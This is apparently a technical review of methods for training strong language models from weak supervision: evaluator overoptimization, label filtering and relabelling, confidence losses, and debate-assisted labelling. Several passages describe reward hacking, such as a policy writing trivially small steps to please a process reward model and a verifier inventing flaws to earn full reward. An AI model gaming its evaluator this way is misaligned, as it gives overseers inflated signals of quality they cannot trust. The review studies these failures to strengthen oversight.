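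### When the policy exploits the evaluator

Stopping at the right point matters because of overoptimization. As a policy trains against an imperfect evaluator, its score keeps rising while the quality of its answers levels off and then declines. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the standard study, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that optimizing against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance as judged by a better one. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), they compared scores from the reward model used in training with scores from a held-out reference model, for reward models of several sizes. The gap between the scores shows how far the policy has come to exploit the reward model's quirks. It grows predictably with the strength of optimization, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*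 (2026).

How much harm this does depends on how the developer uses the scores. Take the earlier example of a mistake that appears in 1 of every 200 solutions, and suppose the evaluator scores it above everything else. Best-of-16 would return a solution with this mistake on about 8% of problems, best-of-256 on 72%, and best-of-1,024 on more than 99%. In a weighted vote over 256 samples, typically only one or two solutions would contain the mistake, and they would rarely decide the result even with the maximum score. Reinforcement learning, however, can make the mistake common enough to dominate the vote as well.

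Sun and colleagues saw a mild sign of this in re-ranking. Weighted voting beat best-of-n, while earlier work had found little difference between the two. They suggested that their evaluator was less effective because the base model was weak and the problems hard, and that best-of-n may have overoptimized the evaluator's scores.

Their paper also gives an example of how much PPO changed the policy's style. Before PPO, the 7B policy answered a question about the surface area of a cube in a few full sentences. Afterwards, it wrote a string of very short steps, most beginning with "So". It answered 6 square inches both times, but the cube has a volume of one cubic foot, so the right answer is 864. Sun and colleagues think the large shift may explain why PPO worked so well on PRM800K. The shift could also mean that the policy learned to exploit the process reward model, which scores each step.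 A policy can get high scores by writing steps too small to be wrong, without fixing the step that matters. One example isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

An evaluator trained on easy problems may be especially vulnerable to exploitation because it learned from the mistakes models make on those problems, and mistakes on hard ones may look different. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy's solutions further from the evaluator's training data. A small evaluator may be even more vulnerable. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), which is about image generation, hypothesizes that reward models that predict human preferences less accurately are easier to exploit.

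Leike left open whether a strong reward model trained on weak labels, as in weak-to-strong training, would withstand optimization. Sun and colleagues studied a related case with reliable easy labels, and their results leave his question mostly open. They show that a policy can train against such an evaluator for up to 500 PPO steps and produce a good checkpoint at some point during training. They don't show how the policy would have scored on hard problems if training had continued, or if the developer had to choose a checkpoint without seeing those scores. Re-running the experiment with the final checkpoint, and plotting the evaluator's score against true accuracy on hard problems throughout training, would come much closer to an answer.

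Several measures reduce overoptimization against the evaluator. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and Sun and colleagues used one. Developers can also average several evaluators, so that a policy has to exploit errors in most of them to score well. Retraining the evaluator on new human feedback also helps, but according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* each round gains less than the one before. Retraining an easy-trained evaluator is also harder because people cannot reliably judge the new solutions to hard problems without help from something like a critic.

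### Evaluators in later training runs

Later work has trained policies against learned evaluators on problems whose answers a program cannot easily check. The evaluators in the two experiments below did not learn from easy problems alone, so neither experiment repeats the test by Sun and colleagues, but the experiments do show which parts of the method matter.

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters using an evaluator with 32 billion, both from the open Qwen3 family. To train the evaluator, they collected the policy's own answers and had a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, label each one right or wrong. The evaluator then rewarded the policy on 3,000 problems without access to reference answers. The policy's average score on five mathematics competitions rose from 35.2% to 43.4%, and its score on physics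 problems rose from 15.6% to 18.8%, although it had trained only on mathematics. The training problems were hard to verify, but not necessarily hard to solve. A rule-based program could not confirm their final answers, which might be matrices or piecewise functions.

The source of the evaluator's training data mattered more than its validation accuracy. Evaluators trained on answers from a weaker or a stronger model improved on their own validation sets, but policies trained with them scored 41.1% and 40.4%, slightly below the 41.9% reached using the same 32B model with no evaluator training. The differences are small, but they give reason to doubt that good validation scores on easy problems predict how well an evaluator will work in training on hard ones.

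The evaluator's size also mattered. Training the 32B evaluator raised the policy's average from 41.9% to 43.4%, but training a 1.7B evaluator on its own answers lowered it slightly, from 38.8% to 37.8%. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the evaluator needs to be clearly more capable than the policy. That is a problem for scalable supervision, where the evaluator is the weaker model. However, the untrained 1.7B evaluator did improve a policy of equal size, from 35.2% to 38.8%, so a capability gap helps but isn't strictly necessary.

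Some of these gains may have little to do with accurate scoring. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites experiments in which Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially even with random or incorrect rewards, while Llama and OLMo models did not. Qwen3 belongs to the same family as Qwen2.5-Math. The choice of evaluator still mattered, since one conventional reward model lowered the Qwen3 policy's average to 29.8% under otherwise similar training. The concern applies less to the MATH experiments because Llemma derives from Llama 2.

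Another of their experiments comes closest to showing the danger of moving from easy problems to hard ones. They trained a 4B policy using either a 1.5B model or GPT-OSS-120B to check its final answers against the correct ones. When the training problems had mostly simple numerical answers, the policy's average score across benchmarks rose from 13.3% to 29.9% with the small checker and 30.5% with GPT-OSS-120B. When the problems had complex mathematical answers, training with GPT-OSS-120B raised the score to 31.8%, but training with the small checker lowered it to 9.5%. This happened even though the small checker had agreed with human judgement on 82.7% of a set of deliberately difficult cases and could see the correct answers, a large advantage over an evaluator that has to judge hard solutions unaided. The policy may have exploited the checker's mistakes or simply learned from unreliable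 rewards, but tests on simple answers would not have revealed either problem.

A developer can also keep retraining the evaluator as the policy improves. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) did this for mathematical proofs. Experts scored an initial set of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a verifier learned to predict the scores and list the flaws it found. Because the verifier could earn full reward by predicting the right score while inventing the flaws, the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses. After they added its feedback to the reward, the average quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the score predictions stayed equally accurate.

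The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. As that model improved, the verifier analysed each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked the flaws it reported. A proof received a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the flaws, and a full score if it confirmed none. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. The final model, with a large amount of computation per problem, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Mathematical experts graded the proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores.

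Shao and colleagues report that their automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if the verifier consistently misses a certain kind of flaw, proofs with that flaw receive full scores and enter the next round of training as correct examples. This would be a bigger problem for a developer with only easy labels. Shao and colleagues' initial expert scores covered olympiad problems, which gave the verifier a chance to learn about flaws in difficult proofs. An evaluator trained on easy problems would start without those examples, and nothing in the training loop would supply them.

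## Deciding which weak labels to keep

A developer who trains on a weak supervisor's labels can try to remove the wrong ones first. Developers usually have no correct answers to compare the labels against, so they rely on the supervisor's confidence. If the supervisor classifies solutions, its confidence is the probability it assigns to its judgment. If it writes solutions, the developer can sample ten answers to a problem and count how many agree. Confidence filtering keeps the labels with confidence above a threshold and discards the others, along with their problems.

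Because confident labels tend to be on easy problems, filtering narrows the supervisor gap by reopening part of the difficulty gap.

### What a filter does to the training set

In this invented example, a supervisor labels 500 easy problems and 500 hard ones, and gets 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right. A filter then keeps the labels for 90% of the easy problems and 20% of the hard ones. Of the labels it keeps, 97% of those for easy problems and 75% of those for hard problems are right.

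| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 500 | 450 |
| Hard problems | 500 | 100 |
| Hard problems with a right label | 300 | 75 |
| Hard problems with a wrong label | 200 | 25 |
| Accuracy of all labels | 77.5% | 93% |
| Hard share of the training set | 50% | 18% |

Label accuracy rises by 15.5 points, but about 11 of those points come from the change in the mix of easy and hard problems. If the developer had picked 450 easy and 100 hard problems at random, 88.6% of the labels would have been right. The filter also discards 225 correct labels on hard problems to remove 175 wrong ones.

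Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much the student learns from hard problems. Burns and colleagues isolated that effect on some of their language tasks by training on equal-sized sets of correctly labeled examples and varying the maximum difficulty. Accuracy generally rose as they allowed harder examples, though large models trained on easy ones often did well too. Smaller models' accuracy fell again once the examples were too hard for them to fit.

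In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained students on chess puzzles whose weak labels had been filtered by a small network. The network reads the supervisor's internal activations and predicts whether each label is right. The filter favoured puzzles with low difficulty ratings, so to isolate the effect of easier puzzles, they also trained students on the weak labels for random puzzles with the same spread of ratings. Compared with an ordinary random sample, this easier mix raised accuracy from 22.1% to 24.8% for a student with 1.7 billion parameters but lowered it from 38.1% to 35.9% for one with 14 billion. The filter raised the larger student's accuracy to 44.1%, so it helped despite the easier mix. The larger student's result is more relevant to weak-to-strong training, where the student is meant to be far ahead of its supervisor.

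### Filtering too much

Shi, Cheng and colleagues studied this trade-off on MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems (*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, 2025). Their supervisors were Llama 3 8B Instruct and DeepSeek 7B Chat, and the students were the pretrained Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek 67B. The supervisors wrote worked solutions to about 7,000 GSM8K and 6,000 MATH problems.

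Without a filter, the Llama student scored 75.2% on GSM8K, compared with 74.8% for its supervisor and 80.4% for a student trained on correct answers. Shi and colleagues attribute the small gain to overfitting, because the student is capable enough to learn the supervisor's errors as well as its correct answers. Burns and colleagues had observed overfitting more directly by tracking accuracy during training. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. On language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have added about 15 points of PGR.

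Shi and colleagues first tried filtering. They sampled ten solutions to each problem from the supervisor, took the most common final answer, and kept the problem only if enough of the ten agreed. Raising the threshold made the labels steadily more accurate, but the students' accuracy on MATH followed a different pattern:

| Agreement required | Llama 3 student | DeepSeek student |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 27.2% | 16.8% |
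| 30% | 27.2% | 21.2% |
| 50% | 30.0% | 17.6% |
| 70% | 34.4% | 16.4% |
| 90% | 32.6% | 12.0% |
| 100% | 22.6% | – |
| *Supervisor's own score* | 23.8% | 11.4% |
| *Student trained on correct answers* | 33.2% | 19.6% |

The best agreement threshold was 70% for Llama and 30% for DeepSeek. When all ten answers had to agree, the Llama student did worse than its supervisor. Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to lower question quality. At this strictest setting, the average MATH level in the training set fell from 3.48 to 2.66, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. The training set also shrinks as the threshold rises, which could account for some of the decline. In a synthetic test in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student trained on 75 weakly labelled examples fitted them perfectly but did no better than its supervisor, while a student trained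 on 2,000 examples did better.

### Bringing the discarded problems back

The remedy is to relabel the discarded problems. The student trained on the filtered set answers them, on the assumption that it is now better than its supervisor. The developer keeps the answers on which the student's samples agree, adds them to the filtered set, and trains a fresh copy of the strong model on the combined set. Shi and colleagues report that this returns the mix of topics and levels to near the original. The table gives test accuracy, with PGR in brackets, at the best thresholds they tried.

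| Student and benchmark | No filter | Filtering | Filtering and relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 75.2% (7%) | 80.3% (99%) | 81.5% (121%) |
| Llama 3, MATH | 27.2% (36%) | 34.4% (113%) | 35.2% (121%) |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 62.4% (51%) | 71.1% (83%) | 72.9% (90%) |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 16.8% (66%) | 21.2% (120%) | 21.8% (127%) |

Most of the improvement comes from filtering. Relabelling helps Llama solve 4 more of the 500 MATH test problems. A PGR above 100% means the student beat the one trained on correct answers, but the gaps here are small. For DeepSeek on MATH, each additional problem solved adds 2.4 points of PGR.

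Choosing the best threshold after seeing the test scores also inflates the results. Across all the threshold pairs that Shi and colleagues list, relabelling beat filtering alone in 28 of 32 cases on GSM8K but only 12 of 28 on MATH, and 4 of 15 for Llama on MATH. A larger test on 5,000 MATH problems is somewhat reassuring, since relabelling helped the DeepSeek student in 9 of 10 cases. The benefit is probably real but small, and on hard problems it depends on thresholds that a developer without hard labels would struggle to choose. Shi and colleagues leave automatic threshold selection to future work.

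Relabelling needs its own filter. Returning every discarded problem with the student's answer attached lowered the Llama student's GSM8K accuracy in three of four comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. With the filter, accuracy rose in all four, by 0.7 to 1.9 points.

### Letting the student overrule its supervisor

The auxiliary confidence loss keeps every problem and changes what the student learns from it. Burns and colleagues point out that their loss is equivalent to training the student towards a blended target:

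$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat{f}(x)$$

As in the original formula, f_w(x) is the supervisor's prediction and f̂(x) is the student's own, rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives a proof an 80% chance of being correct and the student's rounded prediction is 0, meaning incorrect. With α at 0.25, the target is 0.6, which still favours "correct". With α at 0.75, the target is 0.2, which favours the student's answer, "incorrect".

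Once α passes 0.5, the target always favours the student's answer, and the weak label affects only how strongly. For the largest students, α reaches 0.5 after about 13% of training. The weak labels therefore have most of their influence early on, when they teach the student what the task is. After that, training mostly reinforces the student's own answers, right or wrong.

Burns and colleagues' data is balanced, so they set the rounding point to count half of each batch as correct. Rounding this way is practical only when there are few possible answers, so their loss doesn't apply directly to worked solutions like those in the GSM8K experiments.

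On language tasks, the loss reduced copying of the supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the PGR lost by training past the best stopping point fell from about 15 points to 5. But the loss did little to prevent the student from copying errors that are very easy to copy. In the test that wrote the supervisor's label into each prompt, average PGR with the loss was 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

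Later results are mixed. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tests the loss with Qwen-14B as the student. With the much weaker GPT-2 as supervisor, the loss raised accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, from 77.9% to 82.2%. On BoolQ, a reading comprehension task, it lowered accuracy from 65.9% to 62.2%, below GPT-2's own 64.9%. With a better supervisor, Qwen-1.8B, the loss helped on both. In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025), the loss helped GPT-2 students only slightly on a harmlessness data set.

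### Filtering compared with the confidence loss

Filtering relies on the supervisor's confidence, so it fails when the supervisor is confidently wrong, while the loss relies on the student's own predictions and fails when the student can't answer correctly. Two studies used Qwen-1.8B to supervise Qwen-14B on SciQ, which allows a rough comparison. The loss added 1.4 points to plain fine-tuning in one, and filtering with relabelling added 1.1 in the other, a difference too small to favour either method.

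A more important difference is that filtering leaves the labels it keeps unchanged, while a modified loss lets the student overrule them. This matters when the labels express preferences rather than facts, because a student that overrules them may be discarding the information the developer wanted to pass on. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) could not change the loss on OpenAI's closed models, so it imitated the change by training on both the supervisor's answer and the student's own answer to each question. Accuracy improved, but the student picked up less of the style that the supervisor was meant to teach.

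Some methods try to avoid both problems:

- **Weighting labels.** Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, asked the supervisor reworded versions of each question and measured how much its answers varied. Keeping the most certain half beat unfiltered training in 14 of 16 comparisons with equal amounts of data. They also propose giving unreliable answers less weight in training, which keeps every question.
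- **Asking whether the student knows.** The selective method trains a classifier on other labelled data to predict whether the student can answer a question. It uses the student's own label where the answer is probably yes. Elsewhere it keeps the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. It beat the confidence loss in all six comparisons.
- **Using trusted easy labels to judge weak ones.** Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained their filter on correct answers to MATH problems, then applied it to weak solutions for the harder Omni-MATH set. With a 1.7B supervisor and a 4B student, accuracy on a separate competition benchmark, AIME, was 22.0%. It was 20.7% with a confidence filter, 19.6% with no filter and 22.9% with correct labels.

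The last method combines easy-to-hard and weak-to-strong training most directly, since it uses the easy labels to choose which weak labels to trust. It relies on wrong answers showing similar signs on easy and hard problems. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that their filter transferred between data sets with the same answer format but got worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

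### A procedure for filtering

1. **Measure difficulty independently.** Give every problem a difficulty rating from a source other than the supervisor's confidence, such as its competition level or school grade. Otherwise, the filter's own criterion defines which problems count as hard.

2. **Collect a small audit set.** Ask experts to label some problems at each level, and keep these out of training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues choose a threshold by putting an upper bound on the error rate among the labels it keeps. For n kept audit labels with observed error rate r̂, the bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is

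$$U = \hat{r} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Under a conservative bound, certifying an error rate below 10% with 95% confidence takes at least 150 kept labels, even if all of them are right. If the filter keeps a fifth of the hard problems, experts must label 750 hard problems. An exact binomial calculation needs only 29 kept labels with no errors, or about 145 hard problems.

3. **Log each threshold.** Record the number of problems kept, the hard share, the share of each topic, and label accuracy separately for easy and hard problems. An overall error bound is not enough, since a training set made up entirely of easy problems could pass it.

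4. **Recalculate label accuracy at the original mix.** In the invented example, the filtered labels are 93% right overall but only 86% right if half the problems are hard, as they were at the start. If most of the gain disappears in this calculation, the filter is mainly removing hard problems.

5. **Train students at several thresholds, including no filter.** The clearest sign of over-filtering is that label accuracy keeps rising while the student's accuracy on hard audit problems falls. Another is a student that scores below its supervisor. It also helps to train a student on a random sample with the same size and difficulty mix as the filtered set. If that student does just as well, the filter isn't adding anything by picking out the correct labels.

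6. **Return hard problems in stages.** Start by setting a separate threshold for each difficulty level, so that hard problems compete only with each other. Then have the student relabel the problems that remain, and keep the answers on which its samples agree. Send some of the rest to experts. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) suggests choosing problems that combine familiar patterns with hard ones, because even a small share of these can greatly improve the student.

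7. **Check after each addition.** Retrain from the original strong model and measure accuracy on hard audit problems again. Stop when it no longer improves, and report the final score on audit problems that played no part in choosing the thresholds.

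## Using debate to improve weak labels before training the strong model

A developer can use the strong model to make the weak supervisor more accurate before it labels anything, rather than filtering its labels afterward. Lang and colleagues did this with debate, then trained the strong model on the supervisor's labels.

### The procedure

Each item pairs a question with a candidate answer, which is labeled correct or incorrect. For each task, Lang and colleagues sampled up to 20,000 items. As in the three-step experiment, they trained the weak models on half of the items and had them label the other half. The weak model is Qwen-7B, and the strong model is Qwen-14B.

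1. **Debate each item.** Two copies of the pretrained Qwen-14B take opposite sides, assigned at random. One argues that the answer is correct. The other argues that it is incorrect and lists flaws in the first argument. The first copy then replies, which ends the debate after three turns.
2. **Train four weak models.** Each is a copy of Qwen-7B, fine-tuned to predict the correct label from the item with the debate transcript attached. Each copy gets its own set of transcripts, generated with a different random seed.
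3. **Label the other half.** The four models read these items with transcripts attached, and the mean of their predictions becomes the weak label. If they put the chance that an answer is correct at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, the label is 0.65.
4. **Train the student.** A new copy of Qwen-14B learns from these labels.

At full size, this takes 4 × 20,000 × 3 = 240,000 generated arguments per task.

The weak model reads the debate transcript as extra context and learns from correct labels how much to trust it, rather than deciding who won. This matters because the arguments can be poor. In the example Lang and colleagues print, the question is what people use to lift scrap iron, and the candidate answer is electromagnets. The debater against the answer claims that electromagnets only hold magnetic materials and are too weak to lift them. The other debater replies that electromagnets do lift magnetic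 materials. Lang and colleagues take this as a sign that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the reply contradicts the false claim without giving evidence. A reader who knew nothing about electromagnets would have little reason to prefer either side.

### Results on four tasks

The tasks are BoolQ, SciQ, CosmosQA (commonsense reading comprehension) and AnthropicHH (human preferences between an assistant's answers). The table gives accuracy, with PGR in brackets. All rows except the first and last show results for students.

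| | BoolQ | SciQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Weak supervisor, unaided* | 86.0% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 48.8% |
| Plain training on its labels | 88.0% (51.3%) | 91.5% (44.1%) | 88.2% (30.4%) | 49.5% (35.0%) |
| Confidence loss | 88.2% (56.4%) | 91.4% (41.2%) | 87.9% (17.4%) | 49.5% (35.0%) |
| Consultancy | 87.8% (46.2%) | 91.5% (44.1%) | 88.3% (34.8%) | 49.3% (25.0%) |
| Market-making | 87.6% (41.0%) | 91.6% (47.1%) | 88.2% (30.4%) | 49.5% (35.0%) |
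| Debate, one weak model | 88.2% (56.4%) | 91.7% (50.0%) | 88.4% (39.1%) | 49.5% (35.0%) |
| Debate, four weak models sharing transcripts | 88.3% (59.0%) | 91.8% (52.9%) | 88.4% (39.1%) | 49.7% (45.0%) |
| Debate, four weak models with their own transcripts | 88.7% (69.2%) | 92.6% (76.5%) | 88.8% (56.5%) | 50.2% (70.0%) |
| *Strong ceiling* | 89.9% | 93.4% | 89.8% | 50.8% |

The full procedure performed best on every task. On SciQ, it raised accuracy from 91.5% to 92.6%, and therefore PGR from 44.1% to 76.5%. Accuracy on the other tasks rose by 0.6 or 0.7 points.

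Qwen-14B is only twice the size of Qwen-7B, so the supervisor starts just 2.0 to 3.9 points below the ceiling. Because this gap is small, each tenth of a point of accuracy changes PGR by 2.6 to 4.3 points on SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA. Lang and colleagues give no error bars. On a test set of 2,000 items, a 1.1-point gain would be 22 items, and each accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. The effect has the same direction across tasks, so it is unlikely to be entirely due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

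The AnthropicHH result doesn't strengthen the case for debate. Guessing would score about 50% on a balanced two-way task, and the strong model reached only 50.8% after training on correct labels, so it had barely learned the task. The 70% PGR reflects a change from slightly below chance to slightly above it. This is unfortunate because AnthropicHH is the only one of the four tasks that resembles the preference data developers use to train assistants.

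### Where the gain comes from

Most of the improvement comes from using several debates about the same item. With a single debate-assisted weak model, the student gained 0.2 points over plain training on each of the first three tasks. Averaging four weak models that shared transcripts added at most 0.1 points. Giving each model its own transcripts added another 0.8 points on SciQ and 0.4 on BoolQ and CosmosQA.

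A standard result about averages helps explain this. If each weak model's prediction has error variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the mean of k predictions has error variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

With four models and a correlation ρ of 0.9, averaging removes only 7.5% of the variance, compared with 37.5% when ρ is 0.5. Models that read the same misleading argument will tend to make the same mistake, so having them read different debates gives them a better chance of disagreeing. These values of ρ are only illustrations, because Lang and colleagues don't report the correlations.

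The formula fits their test of ensemble size less well. They found a clear gain from three models to four and almost none from four to six. Averaging should give gradually smaller gains, so the sudden step may be noise.

The experiment also lacks a control with four weak models trained without transcripts. Plain training uses the labels of one unaided model, so the comparison with it combines the effects of debate and averaging. The ensemble with shared transcripts doesn't separate these effects either, because its members differ only in their fine-tuning seed. An ensemble made diverse with less compute, such as by training each model on a different sample of the data, might have done as well.

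Two other forms of help did no better than plain training on most tasks. In consultancy, one copy of the strong model argues for a verdict chosen at random, so it defends the wrong one half the time. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weak baseline. In market-making, as implemented here, one copy argues against whatever verdict an unaided weak model gives. Since that model is right on 90% of SciQ items, the argument usually defends the wrong verdict, and the side it takes adds no information beyond the weak model's own verdict.

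They don't say whether these two comparisons used one weak model or four. If they used one, the fair comparison is with the single debate-assisted model, and debate's lead on the first three tasks shrinks to between 0.1 and 0.6 points.

Lang and colleagues varied debate length on two tasks, SciQ and AnthropicHH, and accuracy fell steadily as debates went from three turns to six. They attribute this to Qwen-14B's difficulty following instructions and processing long transcripts, so stronger debaters might benefit from more turns.

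### How accurate was the assisted supervisor?

Lang and colleagues use the unaided weak model as the baseline for every PGR, so a higher PGR could come from better labels, better generalization, or both. They also don't report how accurate the debate-assisted weak models were. The student reached 92.6% on SciQ, which is a 1.6-point improvement if the assisted models' averaged labels were 91% correct, but no improvement if the labels were 92.6% correct. The assisted models could also have been more accurate than the student, since they read the strong model's arguments and the student learned from the items alone.

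Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did report both numbers in an earlier paper, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*. They used SciQ, with Qwen-1.8B-chat as the supervisor and Qwen-7B as both the student and the helper. They prompted the supervisor to judge answers without fine-tuning it on the task. In one setup, Qwen-7B wrote short background knowledge about the question, which the supervisor read before judging the answer. In the other, two copies of Qwen-7B debated the answer over three rounds, and the supervisor read the final arguments from both sides.

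| Help for the supervisor | Supervisor | Student | Student's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 82.6% | 15.0 points |
| Debate, one round | 64.2% | 81.9% | 17.7 points |
| Debate, two rounds | 66.2% | 82.2% | 16.0 points |
| Debate, three rounds | 66.7% | 82.2% | 15.5 points |
| Background knowledge | 74.9% | 84.8% | 9.9 points |
| Background knowledge, 11 runs combined | 76.8% | 85.1% | 8.3 points |

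Background knowledge raised the supervisor's accuracy by 7.3 points and the student's by 2.2. Combining 11 runs added another 1.9 points for the supervisor and 0.3 for the student. The student improved each time, but its lead over the supervisor shrank. The better labels explain the whole gain, and the weak-to-strong step contributed less than before. The same could be true of the debate results from Lang and colleagues, and their published numbers don't rule it out.

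The benefit was even smaller when Sang and colleagues put five labelled examples in the student's prompt instead of fine-tuning it. The student's accuracy rose from 81.9% to 82.1%, and from 83.6% to 84.3% when the prompt also included each label's confidence.

### Why debate failed in 2024

Both the supervisor and the student did slightly worse with debate than with no help. In one failure, the question was what organic chemistry studies, and the candidate answer was hydrogen. The supervisor correctly rejected the answer when given only the question, but accepted it after reading one argument that hydrogen is the most abundant element in living organisms and another that organic chemistry is about compounds containing carbon.

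Sang and colleagues suggest two reasons: their debaters were base models, which follow instructions poorly, and the longer context was too much for a supervisor with 1.8 billion parameters. They also suspect that debate suits subjective questions better than science questions with definite answers. The later results count against this last explanation, since debate helped Lang and colleagues most on the science questions in SciQ.

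The difference in training is a more likely explanation. The supervisor in 2024 had to work out from a prompt how to handle two conflicting arguments, whereas Qwen-7B learned this from thousands of items with correct labels. The later models were also larger, so the two experiments don't isolate the cause. Using a single debate-assisted supervisor added only 0.2 points in the later experiment and lowered the result in the earlier one.

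Training the supervisor on transcripts requires trusted labels. Both halves of the data in the later experiment came from the same distribution, so the weak models labelled the same kind of items they had learned from. A developer with labels only for easy problems would train the weak models on debates about those problems and then rely on them to read debates about hard ones. That would be a new test of easy-to-hard generalization, because arguments about hard problems may mislead a weak reader in ways that arguments about easy ones don't. The next section covers research on when a critic helps a judge at all.

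### More accurate labels and better students

Sang and colleagues also built ensembles from small GPT-2 models without help from a strong model, using two kinds of bagging. One trained each weak model on a different random sample of the data and combined their predictions. The other combined predictions from different layers of GPT-2-medium. Combining layers gave the more accurate supervisor, at 71.9% against 71.4%. Unexpectedly, students of the resampling ensemble did better, by 0.6 points for GPT-2-large and 0.7 for GPT-2-XL. These differences are too small to be conclusive on a test set of 2,000 items.

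*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why this can happen. It studies a linear student, such as one that trains only a final layer on top of fixed internal representations. The student learns the part of a supervisor's error that it can represent, and training filters out the rest. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

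Li and Cai also show that unlabelled data cannot always reveal which case applies. They construct two situations where the supervisors make identical predictions, but the best weights for combining them are 5/8 and 3/8 in one and the reverse in the other. Telling the situations apart requires some correct labels. Their results don't cover fine-tuning a whole language model, which is not linear, but they are a reason to test an ensemble by training a student on its labels as well as by checking the labels.

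This matters for debate because the arguments come from the same pretrained model as the student. If Qwen-14B has a misconception and argues for it persuasively, the resulting label may contain a mistake that Qwen-14B learns easily.

Boosting is another way to build an ensemble, in which each new model focuses on the examples its predecessors got wrong. Sang and colleagues found that their third boosted model was 52% accurate, close to guessing, because it trained mostly on unusual, difficult items. Their boosted labels were up to one point more accurate, but the students trained on them mostly did the same or worse.

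In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) adapted boosting to models that write answers. They give more weight to the tokens (short pieces of text) that earlier models got wrong, and stop adding models when a new one makes as many weighted errors as the pretrained model did. The weak models train only on easy questions. They then answer hard ones together by combining their predictions for each token, and a strong student trains on these answers.

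This design includes the difficulty gap that the debate experiment left out. On harder questions from the same data set, the ensemble improved by up to 4.34% and the student by up to 2.42%. On harder questions from a different data set, the figures were 6% and 2.28%. As with background knowledge in 2024, the student gained less than its supervisor. The method uses less compute because it needs no debaters, and a debate ensemble should have to outperform this kind of ensemble.

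### Larger capability gaps

Lang and colleagues list the small gap between their models as a limitation and propose repeating the test with larger ones, but nobody appears to have published that replication. They ruled out GPT-2 as the supervisor because it was not capable enough to work with a strong model, the same difficulty Ansh described in 2023.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by the same team, kept Qwen-14B as the student and three of the four tasks, but used weaker supervisors. The table shows, for both papers, how many points below the ceiling the student was after plain training.

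| Supervisor | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 5.3 | 9.1 | 8.4 |
| GPT-2 | 15.5 | 24.0 | 17.7 |

A weaker supervisor leaves much more performance for debate to recover, and a real gain would be easier to distinguish from noise. But the later paper does not compare any debate methods. Qwen-1.8B would be the natural supervisor for a replication, since in 2024 a model of that size failed to use debates without being trained on them.

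The ensemble may also help less as the gap between supervisor and student widens. When Sang and colleagues used bagging to improve a GPT-2-small supervisor from 66.1% to 68.9%, a GPT-2-medium student gained 1.9 points, GPT-2-large gained 1.2 and GPT-2-XL gained none. They suspect that the gap had become too wide for the better labels to help.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment at a larger scale. It trained a policy of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judging the solutions. Without debate, the judge read only the solution, and with debate it also read a critique that the policy wrote in a second role. The judge stayed fixed, whereas Lang and colleagues trained their weak models on the debates. The policy also started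 slightly less accurate than the judge and overtook it during training, so the experiment doesn't test a wide initial gap between the two.

Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward came from correct answers. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap, but they measure the gap from the run without debate. The judge alone solved 66.7% of the same validation problems. Measured from that baseline, as PGR is usually defined, the gap recovered would be 76% with debate and 56% without it. The 76% nearly matches the SciQ result, but the supervisor was 3.4 points below the ceiling on SciQ and 10.6 points below it here, so debate added 1.1 points of accuracy on SciQ and 2.1 here.

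## When a critic helps a weak judge

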